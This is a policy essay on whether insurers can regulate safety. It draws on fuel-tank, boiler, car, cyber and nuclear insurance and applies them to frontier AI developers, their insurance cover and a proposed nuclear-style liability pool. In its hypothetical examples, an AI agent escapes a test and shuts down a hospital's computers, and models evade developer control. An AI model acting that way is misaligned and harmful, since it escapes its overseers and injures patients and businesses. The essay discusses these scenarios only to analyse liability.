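In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can do some of a safety regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. Courts know only what the two sides tell them, and agencies often inspect only a small sample of what companies do. An insurer collects data on many customers and loses money when it misjudges their risk. Once it has sold a policy, it makes more money when the customer avoids accidents.

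A shorter version of the article, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, gives examples. Car insurers fund crash tests, and product liability insurers review designs for safety. Employers must insure against injuries at work, and there is some direct evidence that tying their premiums to their injury records made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that this claims too much. Insurance makes customers less careful, and in their view an insurer's discounts and deductibles mostly serve to offset part of that effect. Suppose a group of delivery companies would have 100 crashes a year without insurance and 130 with it. Their insurer puts cameras in the vans, and the total falls to 110. The insurer can truthfully claim to have prevented 20 crashes, but there are still 10 more than there would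 be without insurance.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what each study compares. Only studies that compare outcomes with insurance to outcomes without it measure Trout's net regulatory effect, and such studies are rare.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The strongest evidence for risk-based premiums comes from gas stations. They store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel tanks rust and can leak into drinking water. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a cleanup, by buying insurance or joining a state fund.

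Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund. An owner typically paid about $100 per tank a year, however old the tank was, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost. Michigan's fund ran out of money, so the state closed it to new claims. From July 1995, owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

Private insurers based premiums on a tank's age, construction and leak history. In 2004, one large insurer's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10% to 20%. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and cost roughly $2,700 by bringing the expense forward, so the discount was just large enough to change the owner's decision.

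*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks before and after the change. Michigan's yearly rate fell from 6.5 leaks per 100 stations in 1990–94 to 2.6 in 1996–2003, while Illinois's fell from 5.2 to 2.8. Leaks became rarer everywhere as stations closed and newer tanks replaced old ones, but Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 per 100 stations more than Illinois's, a difference of over 20% of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 stations, that difference amounts to more than 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and about $400 million saved on cleanups.

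Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states. But the stations that closed in Michigan had been leakier, which accounts for about half of its extra improvement. The other half came from stations that stayed open, which got rid of more of their old tanks than stations in Illinois did.

The study has weaknesses. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve anyway. Some owners may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, although the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers usually tested a site before purchase. Yin and colleagues wanted someone to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds.

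A bigger limitation is that they compared risk-based insurance with a flat-fee fund, which is about the worst arrangement for moral hazard. In the delivery example, this comparison corresponds to the fall from 130 crashes to 110. Uninsured stations might not have been careful either, because many were too small to pay for a large cleanup. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines are a weak deterrent for the same reason.

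Government also deserves some of the credit. Federal rules gave owners until December 1998 to protect old tanks against rust. Insurers enforced this standard more strictly than the state funds did, often refusing to cover tanks that didn't yet meet it. A federal official told the researchers that state fund administrators with the power to limit payments to owners who broke the rules didn't always use it, because owners and legislators regarded the money as an entitlement.

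### Steam boilers and inspection

Boiler insurers relied more on inspections than on pricing. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year a group of businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company insured it and returned regularly to look for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves. An owner who ignored their advice could lose coverage.

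Inspection suited boilers because an engineer could see or measure many of the faults that caused explosions. Insurers also had good reason to pay for inspections, because a visit cost far less than an explosion.

Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers. Steel and manufacturing improved, and careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. States also regulated boilers. Massachusetts passed a law in 1907, after an explosion at a Brockton shoe factory killed 58 people. Many states now accept inspections by insurers' engineers as proof that a boiler meets the legal standard, so the public and private layers support each other.

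### Compulsory car insurance and traffic deaths

Car insurance provides the clearest warning that insurance can increase harm. In 2004, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia concluded that traffic deaths rose when more drivers had insurance. They estimated the effect using changes in American state laws from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. Trout counts this as strong evidence of moral hazard.

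Insurers at the time could raise a customer's premium after a crash, but they could do little to prevent dangerous driving because they couldn't see whether the customer was speeding or driving tired.

States didn't adopt these laws at random, and a state with worsening road safety might have been more likely to act. Cohen and Dehejia's method tries to allow for this, but it assumes that the laws affected deaths only by changing how many drivers had insurance. Compulsory insurance also helps injured people get compensation, so the finding doesn't make it a mistake.

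Insurers can reduce harm more when they can monitor how their customers drive. Trout describes a more recent American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. The drivers in the study had volunteered, so careless drivers might not respond as well.

### Why cyber insurance disappointed

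Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, because it also covers fast-changing software that many customers share. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which precautions worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their advice every year, much faster than government could change its rules.

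*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the cyber insurance market helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability but did little to make them more secure. Schwarcz is the same sceptic who wrote with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.

Cyber insurers had poor data on attacks. Companies had to report some breaches of personal information, but many other attacks stayed secret. Old data also quickly became less useful because attackers, unlike physical hazards such as rust, change their methods when their targets improve their defences. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers.

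Cyber insurers mostly asked customers about their security instead of testing it. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, even if a few forgotten accounts still needed only a password and any one of them could let an attacker in. Most insurers then based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might pay the same as before.

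Price competition can discourage insurers from paying for security tests. Suppose an insurer charges a business $40,000 a year and expects to pay $20,000 in claims. A thorough security test would cost the insurer $15,000 and reduce expected claims by $5,000 a year, leaving it $10,000 worse off in the first year. The customer could move to a rival before the test paid for itself. A rival that relied on a questionnaire instead could also charge less and win the customer that way.

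**Confidential findings.** A report on how an attacker breached a company could help other companies defend themselves, but it could also help the victims sue. Insurers may therefore avoid collecting the details. Trout, summarising Schwarcz and Wolff's longer paper, says that insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information confidential, which reduces a company's liability but increases the risk of harm. Liability insurers have similarly concentrated on coaching employers to avoid job discrimination lawsuits rather than on improving the workplace.

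Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat these failures. They also note that AI losses fall under several kinds of policy, so insurers may build expertise more slowly than they did with separate cyber policies. They want government to require incident reports, audits and tests now. In cybersecurity, the law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure came in 2022, ten years after the officials' meeting. California has gone further in this direction with AI. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, makes large companies report their risks and safeguards rather than focusing on liability, as an earlier, vetoed bill did (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

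The comparison is persuasive about businesses that use AI, which are numerous and mostly buy modest policies, but less so about frontier developers. A $5 billion policy for Kestrel would bring in $10 million a year in premiums, so its insurer could afford a $1 million audit much more easily than the cyber insurer could its $15,000 test. Insurers have told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones.

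Even a crude premium could do some good. Suppose an insurer charges a developer according to how widely it deploys its models, so that doubling deployment about doubles the premium. The developer gets no discount for better safeguards, but it has some reason to expand more slowly, which would help if competition is making developers release models too quickly.

### Whether the new security requirements cut claims

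After the ransomware losses, insurers raised premiums and asked for better security. Many came to require multi-factor authentication for cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication an industry standard, although it dates this to the 2010s. Software companies and regulators were also promoting it.

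American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017. This share, called the loss ratio, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level, according to Trout. But a lower loss ratio doesn't prove that anyone became safer, because insurers can also reduce it by raising premiums, excluding more kinds of attack or lowering policy limits. For example, if insurers collect $100 million and pay out $70 million, the ratio is 70%. If they then raise premiums by half and claims stay the same, it falls to about 47%.

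Companies that use multi-factor authentication are probably careful in other ways, so comparing their claims with those of companies that don't use it wouldn't show whether insurers' requirements reduced harm. A better test would follow similar companies whose insurers introduced the requirement at different times. The market has recovered and multi-factor authentication has spread, which suggests that insurers can help establish a basic precaution once large losses have frightened them, but doesn't show how many attacks this prevented.

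The two sides also disagree about why the losses surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers understood ransomware poorly. Trout blames the pandemic, because the sudden move to remote work left companies exposed. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but it can't explain the part of the surge that came in 2019.

### How insurers priced four kinds of disaster

An insurer can predict its total losses accurately without making any customer safer, but it is unlikely to price safety well if it misses a whole kind of loss. Trout examines four cases and concludes that insurers usually cope with known dangers, even when unsure of the odds, but fail badly when they haven't identified a danger.

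*Cyberattacks.* The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet premiums stayed stable for the next two years. The failed CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggest that it didn't raise premiums much either. This is good evidence that insurers charged enough in total. But they also set low coverage limits and excluded the worst attacks, so their premiums reflected only part of the risk.

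Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did not, because they hadn't expected long lockdowns. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Nuclear accidents are the most impressive case. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers were allowing for one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, and the report's implies one every 200. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Their caution may have helped as much as their knowledge, since insurers usually charge extra when they are uncertain.

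Nuclear insurers also charge some plants higher premiums than others. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers reactors, has its own engineers inspect them and adds a surcharge for poor results. Its ratings tend to agree with those of the government regulator and of INPO, the operators' own inspection body. This agreement is evidence that the pool judges individual plants well, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the surcharges prevented.

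Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism under ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then withdrew the cover or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Trout's distinction between known and unknown dangers is useful, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. Everyone knew that pandemics happened, but business insurers did not foresee how one would lead to claims on their policies. AI insurers could make the same mistake, for instance by preparing for an escaped model that attacks other companies but overlooking an ordinary property policy that would also have to pay. Trout recommends looking systematically for new dangers, since insurers can start to plan for a risk once someone has identified it.

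### A checklist for frontier AI

The table compares the conditions where insurers appear to have reduced harm with those where they have not. The car column describes insurance before electronic monitoring.

| Condition | Fuel tanks | Boilers | Cars | Cyber | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer can check the precautions that matter most | Yes | Yes | No | Seldom | Partly |
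| Careful customers get cheaper cover, or careless ones lose it | Yes | Yes | Only after crashes or offences | Sometimes | Not yet shown |
| Checking costs little compared with the premium or possible loss | Yes | Yes | No | Only for large policies | Yes, if policies are large |
| Past failures are a good guide to future ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The insurer hears about most incidents | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly |
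| One fault rarely hits many customers at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first three conditions matter most because they distinguish tank and boiler insurance from car and cyber insurance. Car insurers had plenty of data and steady, independent losses, but they couldn't see how people drove. An AI insurer would be in between, because it could verify a developer's security much more easily than a model's honesty, and honesty may matter more.

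Trout stretches the fuel tank research by treating it as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution. In Michigan, about one station in 15 had a leak each year before the change, and the average cleanup cost $125,000. Insurers could learn from thousands of leaks, but an AI insurer may never see two similar catastrophes.

The nuclear case is more encouraging because nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from. Their engineers understood how a reactor could fail and could inspect the parts involved. AI evaluators don't yet understand models that well, and a developer can replace its main model several times while a reactor keeps its original design.

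Some of the missing conditions are easier to supply than others. Governments can require developers to report incidents and share the reports with insurers, which would avoid one of the worst problems in cyber insurance. Developers can let evaluators who already have access share their findings with an underwriter. It would be harder to stop many businesses from depending on the same few models, so an insurer would still have to limit how much it could lose from a single fault.

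Compulsory insurance isn't on the list because its results were mixed. The law required tank owners and, in many states, drivers to have insurance. Leaks fell where insurers could inspect a tank's records and base the price on its age, but traffic deaths rose because insurers couldn't see how their customers drove.

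## Finding cover for AI developers in 2026

A large AI company can buy the same insurance policies as any other large company, plus a few written for AI, but the coverage available is tiny compared with the cost of a disaster.

### What ordinary policies might pay for

Suppose an AI agent at Osprey, the invented company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. Patients are hurt, their records leak and the hospital loses income. Osprey's shareholders then sue its directors for ignoring warnings. Four of Osprey's insurance policies might each cover part of the losses.

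| Policy | What it might pay for | What the insurer might argue |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | The patients' injuries | An agent's actions aren't an accident |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | The hospital's lost income | The hospital wasn't a customer, and a test isn't a professional service |
| Cyber | The leaked records | The policy covers attacks on Osprey, not attacks by its software |
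| Directors and officers (D&O) | The shareholders' lawsuit | The directors knew about the danger and hid it |

Nobody knows how courts would settle most of these arguments. The National Law Review predicts disputes over what counts as an accident or a professional service, because insurers wrote these policies with human decisions in mind. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks D&O and cyber policies may also apply when investors or regulators accuse a company of exaggerating what its AI can do.

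Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, the Hindustan Times reports. Silent cover can help the customer, since American courts often interpret an unclear policy against the insurer that wrote it. But an insurer that never meant to cover AI hasn't charged for it, so Osprey gets no discount for being careful.

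### What the new exclusions remove

Insurers are now starting to mention AI explicitly in their policies, mostly to exclude it. Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO's new forms let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies in three ways.

| Form | What it removes | A claim it could defeat |
|---|---|---|
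| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A robot controlled by generative AI injures a visitor |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a rival |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work | A balcony collapses because of an error in an AI-assisted design |

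The forms are optional but broad. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the definition in CG 40 47, which includes any system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Everything Osprey sells would meet that definition. If its general liability policy included this form, the policy would still pay if a visitor slipped in the lobby, but probably not if a chatbot's advice injured someone. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

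Another insurer, Berkley, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the exclusion applies to developing AI as well as using it. It would make those policies nearly worthless to a company whose whole business is developing AI.

Insurers have some reason to worry about AI-related lawsuits. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found almost eleven times as many in 2025 as in 2021. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, argues that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover these customers at all. But Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that exclusions would cause more disputes, and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Insurers that want Marsh's business may therefore use the forms sparingly.

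### Where the figure of 2,369 exclusions comes from

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. This number often appears as evidence of the insurers' retreat. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes a review with a matching number by Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, but the review itself describes the number rather differently.

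Trades Coverage found 4,078 records in state insurance filings up to 31 July, from 49 states and the District of Columbia. The familiar figure of 2,369 counts only the records already in force and omits another 1,709 that insurers had filed. The records cover several kinds of policy, including general liability, umbrella, package, and errors and omissions.

The number of records doesn't show how many insurers or policies use the exclusions. One insurer filing the same form in 30 states would presumably create 30 records, and an insurer with a form in force may attach it to thousands of policies or to none. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, whether or not it plans to use them. In July, Lam didn't know how many insurers were using the exclusions.

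The count also doesn't measure what a frontier developer can buy. About 97% of the records concern policies that contractors and small businesses commonly carry, and all of them come from the admitted market, where state regulators review insurers' forms. Large and unusual risks often go to specialist insurers outside that market, where there are no such filings to count. The 2,369 records are good evidence that insurers want the option of excluding AI from ordinary businesses' policies, but they are poor evidence about Osprey.

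The exclusions could still affect Osprey indirectly. A bank that loses its cover for AI mistakes may ask Osprey to promise to pay for them. If thousands of customers did the same, the few companies least able to insure the risk would take on what their customers' insurers had refused.

### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell policies that say plainly that they cover AI. The best-known sellers mostly insure ordinary product failures:

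- Munich Re, the reinsurer mentioned earlier, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. A company selling a fraud detector might promise its customers a certain accuracy, and Munich Re would pay if the model fell short.
- Armilla, a Canadian firm, covers AI products that perform worse than expected. When it launched the cover in 2025, its example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.
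- Testudo, a British firm working with the Lloyd's of London market, concentrates on lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also backed by Lloyd's, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to using insurance to make AI safer. It covers six subjects: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To get a certificate for its AI sales agent, for example, a company must have an accredited outside auditor check that it has the required safeguards. Schellman, an American assessment firm, was the first such auditor. Testers also try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by revealing a customer's personal data, and repeat the tests every three months because agents change quickly.

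Rune Kvist, who co-founded AIUC after working at Anthropic, compares the standard to airbags, which can lower a driver's insurance premiums. He told Fortune (2025) that AI systems that pass the audit could get better insurance terms. This is a seller's prediction rather than a measured discount. The prediction would be more persuasive if AIUC published how much less certified companies pay for insurance and whether they make fewer claims.

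AIUC also has mixed incentives. It has a reason to be strict because it wants few claims, but it also wants many companies to pass because certified companies are its customers. If the insurers at Lloyd's carry most of the losses, they should check that the standard isn't too easy.

AIUC-1's larger limitation is that it certifies a product, so an underwriter would learn almost nothing about Osprey's internal research models from a certificate for its customer service agent.

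AI insurance policies can also exclude the systems that matter most. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a model named in the policy and used for its stated purpose. Osprey's unreleased models would probably not be named. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model, since nobody can fully explain how one works.

### What Anthropic told investors

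Anthropic, as a buyer of insurance, confirms much of this in its registration statement, filed on 26 October. It warns that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole industry to cover, and says it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted by the National Law Review.

Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger in an IPO filing, and the risk section of Anthropic's runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A warning there therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic expects the loss. But insurance sellers agree with Anthropic that cover is in short supply. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

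*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no upper limit. If one fault cost 1,000 customers $2 million each and the indemnities covered that kind of loss, Anthropic would owe $2 billion, while any insurance it had would pay only up to the policy limit.

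Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books, and Sellers reports that insurance didn't cover the full amount. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, so the settlement came to about 1% of the total. This was a copyright case, so it provides no evidence about how insurers would treat an escaped model, but it does show a frontier developer relying mainly on its own wealth rather than insurance to pay for a large loss.

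The filing also mentions rising costs for directors and officers (D&O) insurance. Any company pays more for this cover when it sells shares to the public, because it gains thousands of shareholders who can sue. Without a breakdown of the increase, no one can tell whether insurers are already charging Anthropic for safety risk.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House AI task force, sees another use for D&O cover. He suggested an insurer could sometimes refuse to pay if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the September accord. That might frighten directors into fixing the problem, but it might also encourage managers to keep such reports out of writing, which would make auditors' jobs harder.

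### OpenAI's cover and the use of captives

OpenAI has disclosed less. It confidentially filed a draft registration statement in May, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that the risk section remains private and that the company won't go public before 2027.

The best public figure for OpenAI's insurance dates from October 2025 and is disputed. The Financial Times reported that month that the company had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Another source put the amount much lower, according to Dey (2025), and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that it fell far short of the potential claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own. In a job advertisement, *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, the company sought someone to study whether a captive is feasible, so it apparently hadn't settled the question by then.

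Microsoft, Meta and Google have all used captives, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. The owner of a captive has to set money aside before a loss, and the captive can buy reinsurance from outside companies. But if Osprey puts $500 million into a captive and then faces a $2 billion claim, the captive pays out Osprey's own $500 million and Osprey still owes the other $1.5 billion.

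A captive is also a weak check on its owner, because its underwriter works for Osprey and any excess premium Osprey pays comes back to it as the captive's profit. Only the part of the risk that an outside reinsurer accepts gets an independent price.

### Do premiums already influence frontier safety?

The sums below are very different kinds of money, but they show how little of the risk insurers have taken on.

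| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit for AI errors | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported AI cover in 2025 (disputed) | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Trout's estimate of the most insurers could cover for one company | About $20 billion |
| The biggest AI companies' potential liabilities, according to specialist insurers | Tens or hundreds of billions |
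| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June | $131.7 billion |

The estimate of potential liabilities comes from companies that sell AI insurance and therefore have an incentive to overstate it. But even if it were ten times too high, the largest liabilities would still far exceed the cover offered by the policies known to be on sale.

Halving the risk of disaster costs Kestrel, the developer from the earlier pricing example, $300 million a year. With a $300 million policy, halving that risk would cut expected claims by $300,000 a year, so even the largest fair discount on the premium would cover only a thousandth of the cost.

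Premiums could matter more for common, smaller losses. If Kestrel had a 10% chance each year of using up the same policy on claims over bad chatbot advice, halving that chance would be worth $15 million a year, which could pay for a lot of testing. So Kvist's argument is plausible for businesses selling AI agents, especially if their customers insist on insurance.

Insurance is predicted to make frontier AI developers safer, but so far none is publicly known to have delayed a model or changed a training run to get a lower premium. Insurers do test some AI products before covering them, which the Hindustan Times calls a de facto audit. But these policies are too small to give insurers much reason to examine a frontier model closely.

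### The case for bringing insurers back

Insurers have retreated from AI even though customers are eager for cover. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) compares AI with the early years of cyber insurance and emphasises the lack of data on losses. An insurer that can't estimate its claims has to guess at a price or stay out of the market.

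Allen proposes four remedies. One is a national incident database with two tracks, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would reduce the secrecy that hampered cyber insurers, though it would help most with frequent failures, such as agents that leak data. Another is for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, to help bring the parties together.

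Allen wants insurance to speed up AI adoption rather than slow it. That is a reasonable aim for a hospital deciding whether to use a scheduling agent, but an insurer that is supposed to restrain Osprey must sometimes slow adoption. If the insurer made Osprey's models easier to sell without examining how Osprey builds them, adoption would increase and the worst risks would be unchanged.

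## Requiring insurance against catastrophic harm

The market won't supply large policies for frontier developers on its own. Kestrel, the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets, has little reason to insure against harm that exceeds those assets, and insurers are reluctant to sell such coverage. A law could require developers to buy it, but would also have to ensure that someone sold it. American nuclear law has dealt with both problems since 1957.

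### What an insurance law has to settle

Such a law first needs to say which companies it covers. Anthropic's draft federal bill is about testing, but its definitions would also suit an insurance law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind the bill covers a company with very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending threshold is useful because it would cover Heron, the invented company whose revenue was too low for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Heron spends about $5 billion a year on AI, so it would have to insure.

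The law must then define what counts as a catastrophe. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that threatens to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. An insurance law that copied this list would not cover a market crash caused by thousands of AI agents working as intended, so it should probably name that risk too.

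A high minimum policy limit gives victims more money and the insurer more reason to inspect the developer, but if the limit is too high, nobody will sell the policy. The law also has to define who counts as an insurer, because a financially weak one could fail in the same disaster as its customer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require catastrophe bonds as a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe happened. The money would be set aside before any disaster, though bondholders would be less likely than an insurer to inspect the developer.

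A developer could most easily defeat the purpose of an insurance mandate by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Nuclear law lets operators use self-insurance for their first layer of protection, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist. If an AI law did the same, a rich developer could move some of its own money into a captive and never have its risks assessed by an outside underwriter.

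### How nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the money for an accident at an American nuclear plant comes in layers:

1. The plant's own liability insurance pays the first $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, sells this cover.
2. The owners of all the large reactors share the remaining cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because nobody owes them until an accident happens.
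3. If that isn't enough, each owner may have to pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress decides what to do about any harm that remains.

NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counted 95 reactors in the scheme in July 2025, including a closed one in California. The retrospective premiums could raise 95 × $158 million, or about $15 billion. Adding the first $500 million makes $15.5 billion, and the surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the Act's cap on the industry's liability for one accident.

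Suppose a nuclear accident causes $8 billion of harm. The plant's insurance pays $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $7.5 billion, at about $79 million per reactor. A company that owns ten reactors in another state would owe about $790 million for somebody else's mistake. This is one reason for operators to accept inspections by their industry body, INPO.

The Act also makes it easier for victims to collect, because operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the cover then available. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody has tested whether operators would pay for one another promptly.

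Reactor owners wouldn't have to pay all at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says an owner must pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in one year. At that rate, paying the full $158 million would take more than six years, which protects the owners but could leave victims waiting.

If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised to review the accident and do what is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public" (the Act, quoted in *Senate Report 109-99*). The Act doesn't say where the money would come from.

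### Is the cap on liability a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say it subsidizes nuclear operators, because they don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of harm to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Act would limit liability for a similar American accident to $47.8 billion, leaving taxpayers or victims to bear the other $42 billion or more.

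The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of harm. The cap excludes $73.7 billion of that, so the free protection is worth $73.7 billion ÷ 100,000, or $737,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the protection is worth about $7.4 million a year. By comparison, the average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its liability insurance in 2025.

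Supporters reply that victims get money they might otherwise never receive. A utility worth $20 billion couldn't pay for a $90 billion disaster even if its liability were uncapped, and the shared pool might add to what it could pay. That is a good defence of the pool, but it doesn't justify giving away protection from liability above the cap, which the government could charge for.

A less familiar problem is that the operator at fault pays the same retrospective premium as everyone else, only 1/95 of the shared payments for each reactor it owns. Sharing the payments gives operators a stake in one another's safety, but it also weakens their financial incentive to prevent accidents at their own reactors. The operator at fault still loses its reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful.

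### The same scheme with five AI developers

Suppose Congress copies the nuclear industry's insurance scheme for five AI developers. Each buys $2 billion of insurance and promises to pay up to $10 billion after a disaster at any of the five.

| | Nuclear operators, without the surcharge | Five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contributions | 95 reactors | 5 developers |
| First layer | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
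| Largest later contribution | $158 million per reactor | $10 billion per developer |
| Total | $15.5 billion | $52 billion |
| Share of a very large disaster covered | 17% of $90 billion | 10% of $500 billion |

Each developer's contribution is about 63 times as large as a reactor's, yet the fund covers a smaller share of the disaster's cost. To cover all $500 billion, each developer would have to promise $99.6 billion, about twice what Kestrel owns.

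Having fewer contributors strengthens each one's interest in the others' safety. Suppose Kestrel has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing the disaster and could halve it by spending $300 million a year. That would save each of the other four 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. Together they would save $40 million a year, so they would have good reason to ask to see Kestrel's safeguards.

But the scheme weakens Kestrel's own incentive to reduce the risk. Without the scheme, a disaster would take all $50 billion that Kestrel owns, so halving the risk saves Kestrel $50 million a year. Under the scheme, if the law caps its liability as nuclear law does, Kestrel saves only $10 million on its expected contribution and $2 million on a risk-based premium. The five developers together save $52 million, barely more than the $50 million Kestrel would have saved alone.

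The remedy is to make Kestrel pay first from its own assets, with the other developers paying only what is left. Kestrel would then save $52 million, including the lower premium, and its rivals would still save $40 million. The fund would rise to $92 billion. This clearly improves on the nuclear model, but the combined saving of $92 million still wouldn't cover $300 million of safety work.

The fund could fail if several developers had disasters at once. Suppose attackers find a way to remove the safeguards from all five companies' models, and each company has a disaster in the same month. Each developer would owe $10 billion for each disaster, or $50 billion in total, and there would be no unaffected company to help. Even a single disaster might scare investors and customers away from the whole industry just as the payments came due. Developers should therefore have to set aside some of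 the money, or get bank guarantees, before any disaster happens.

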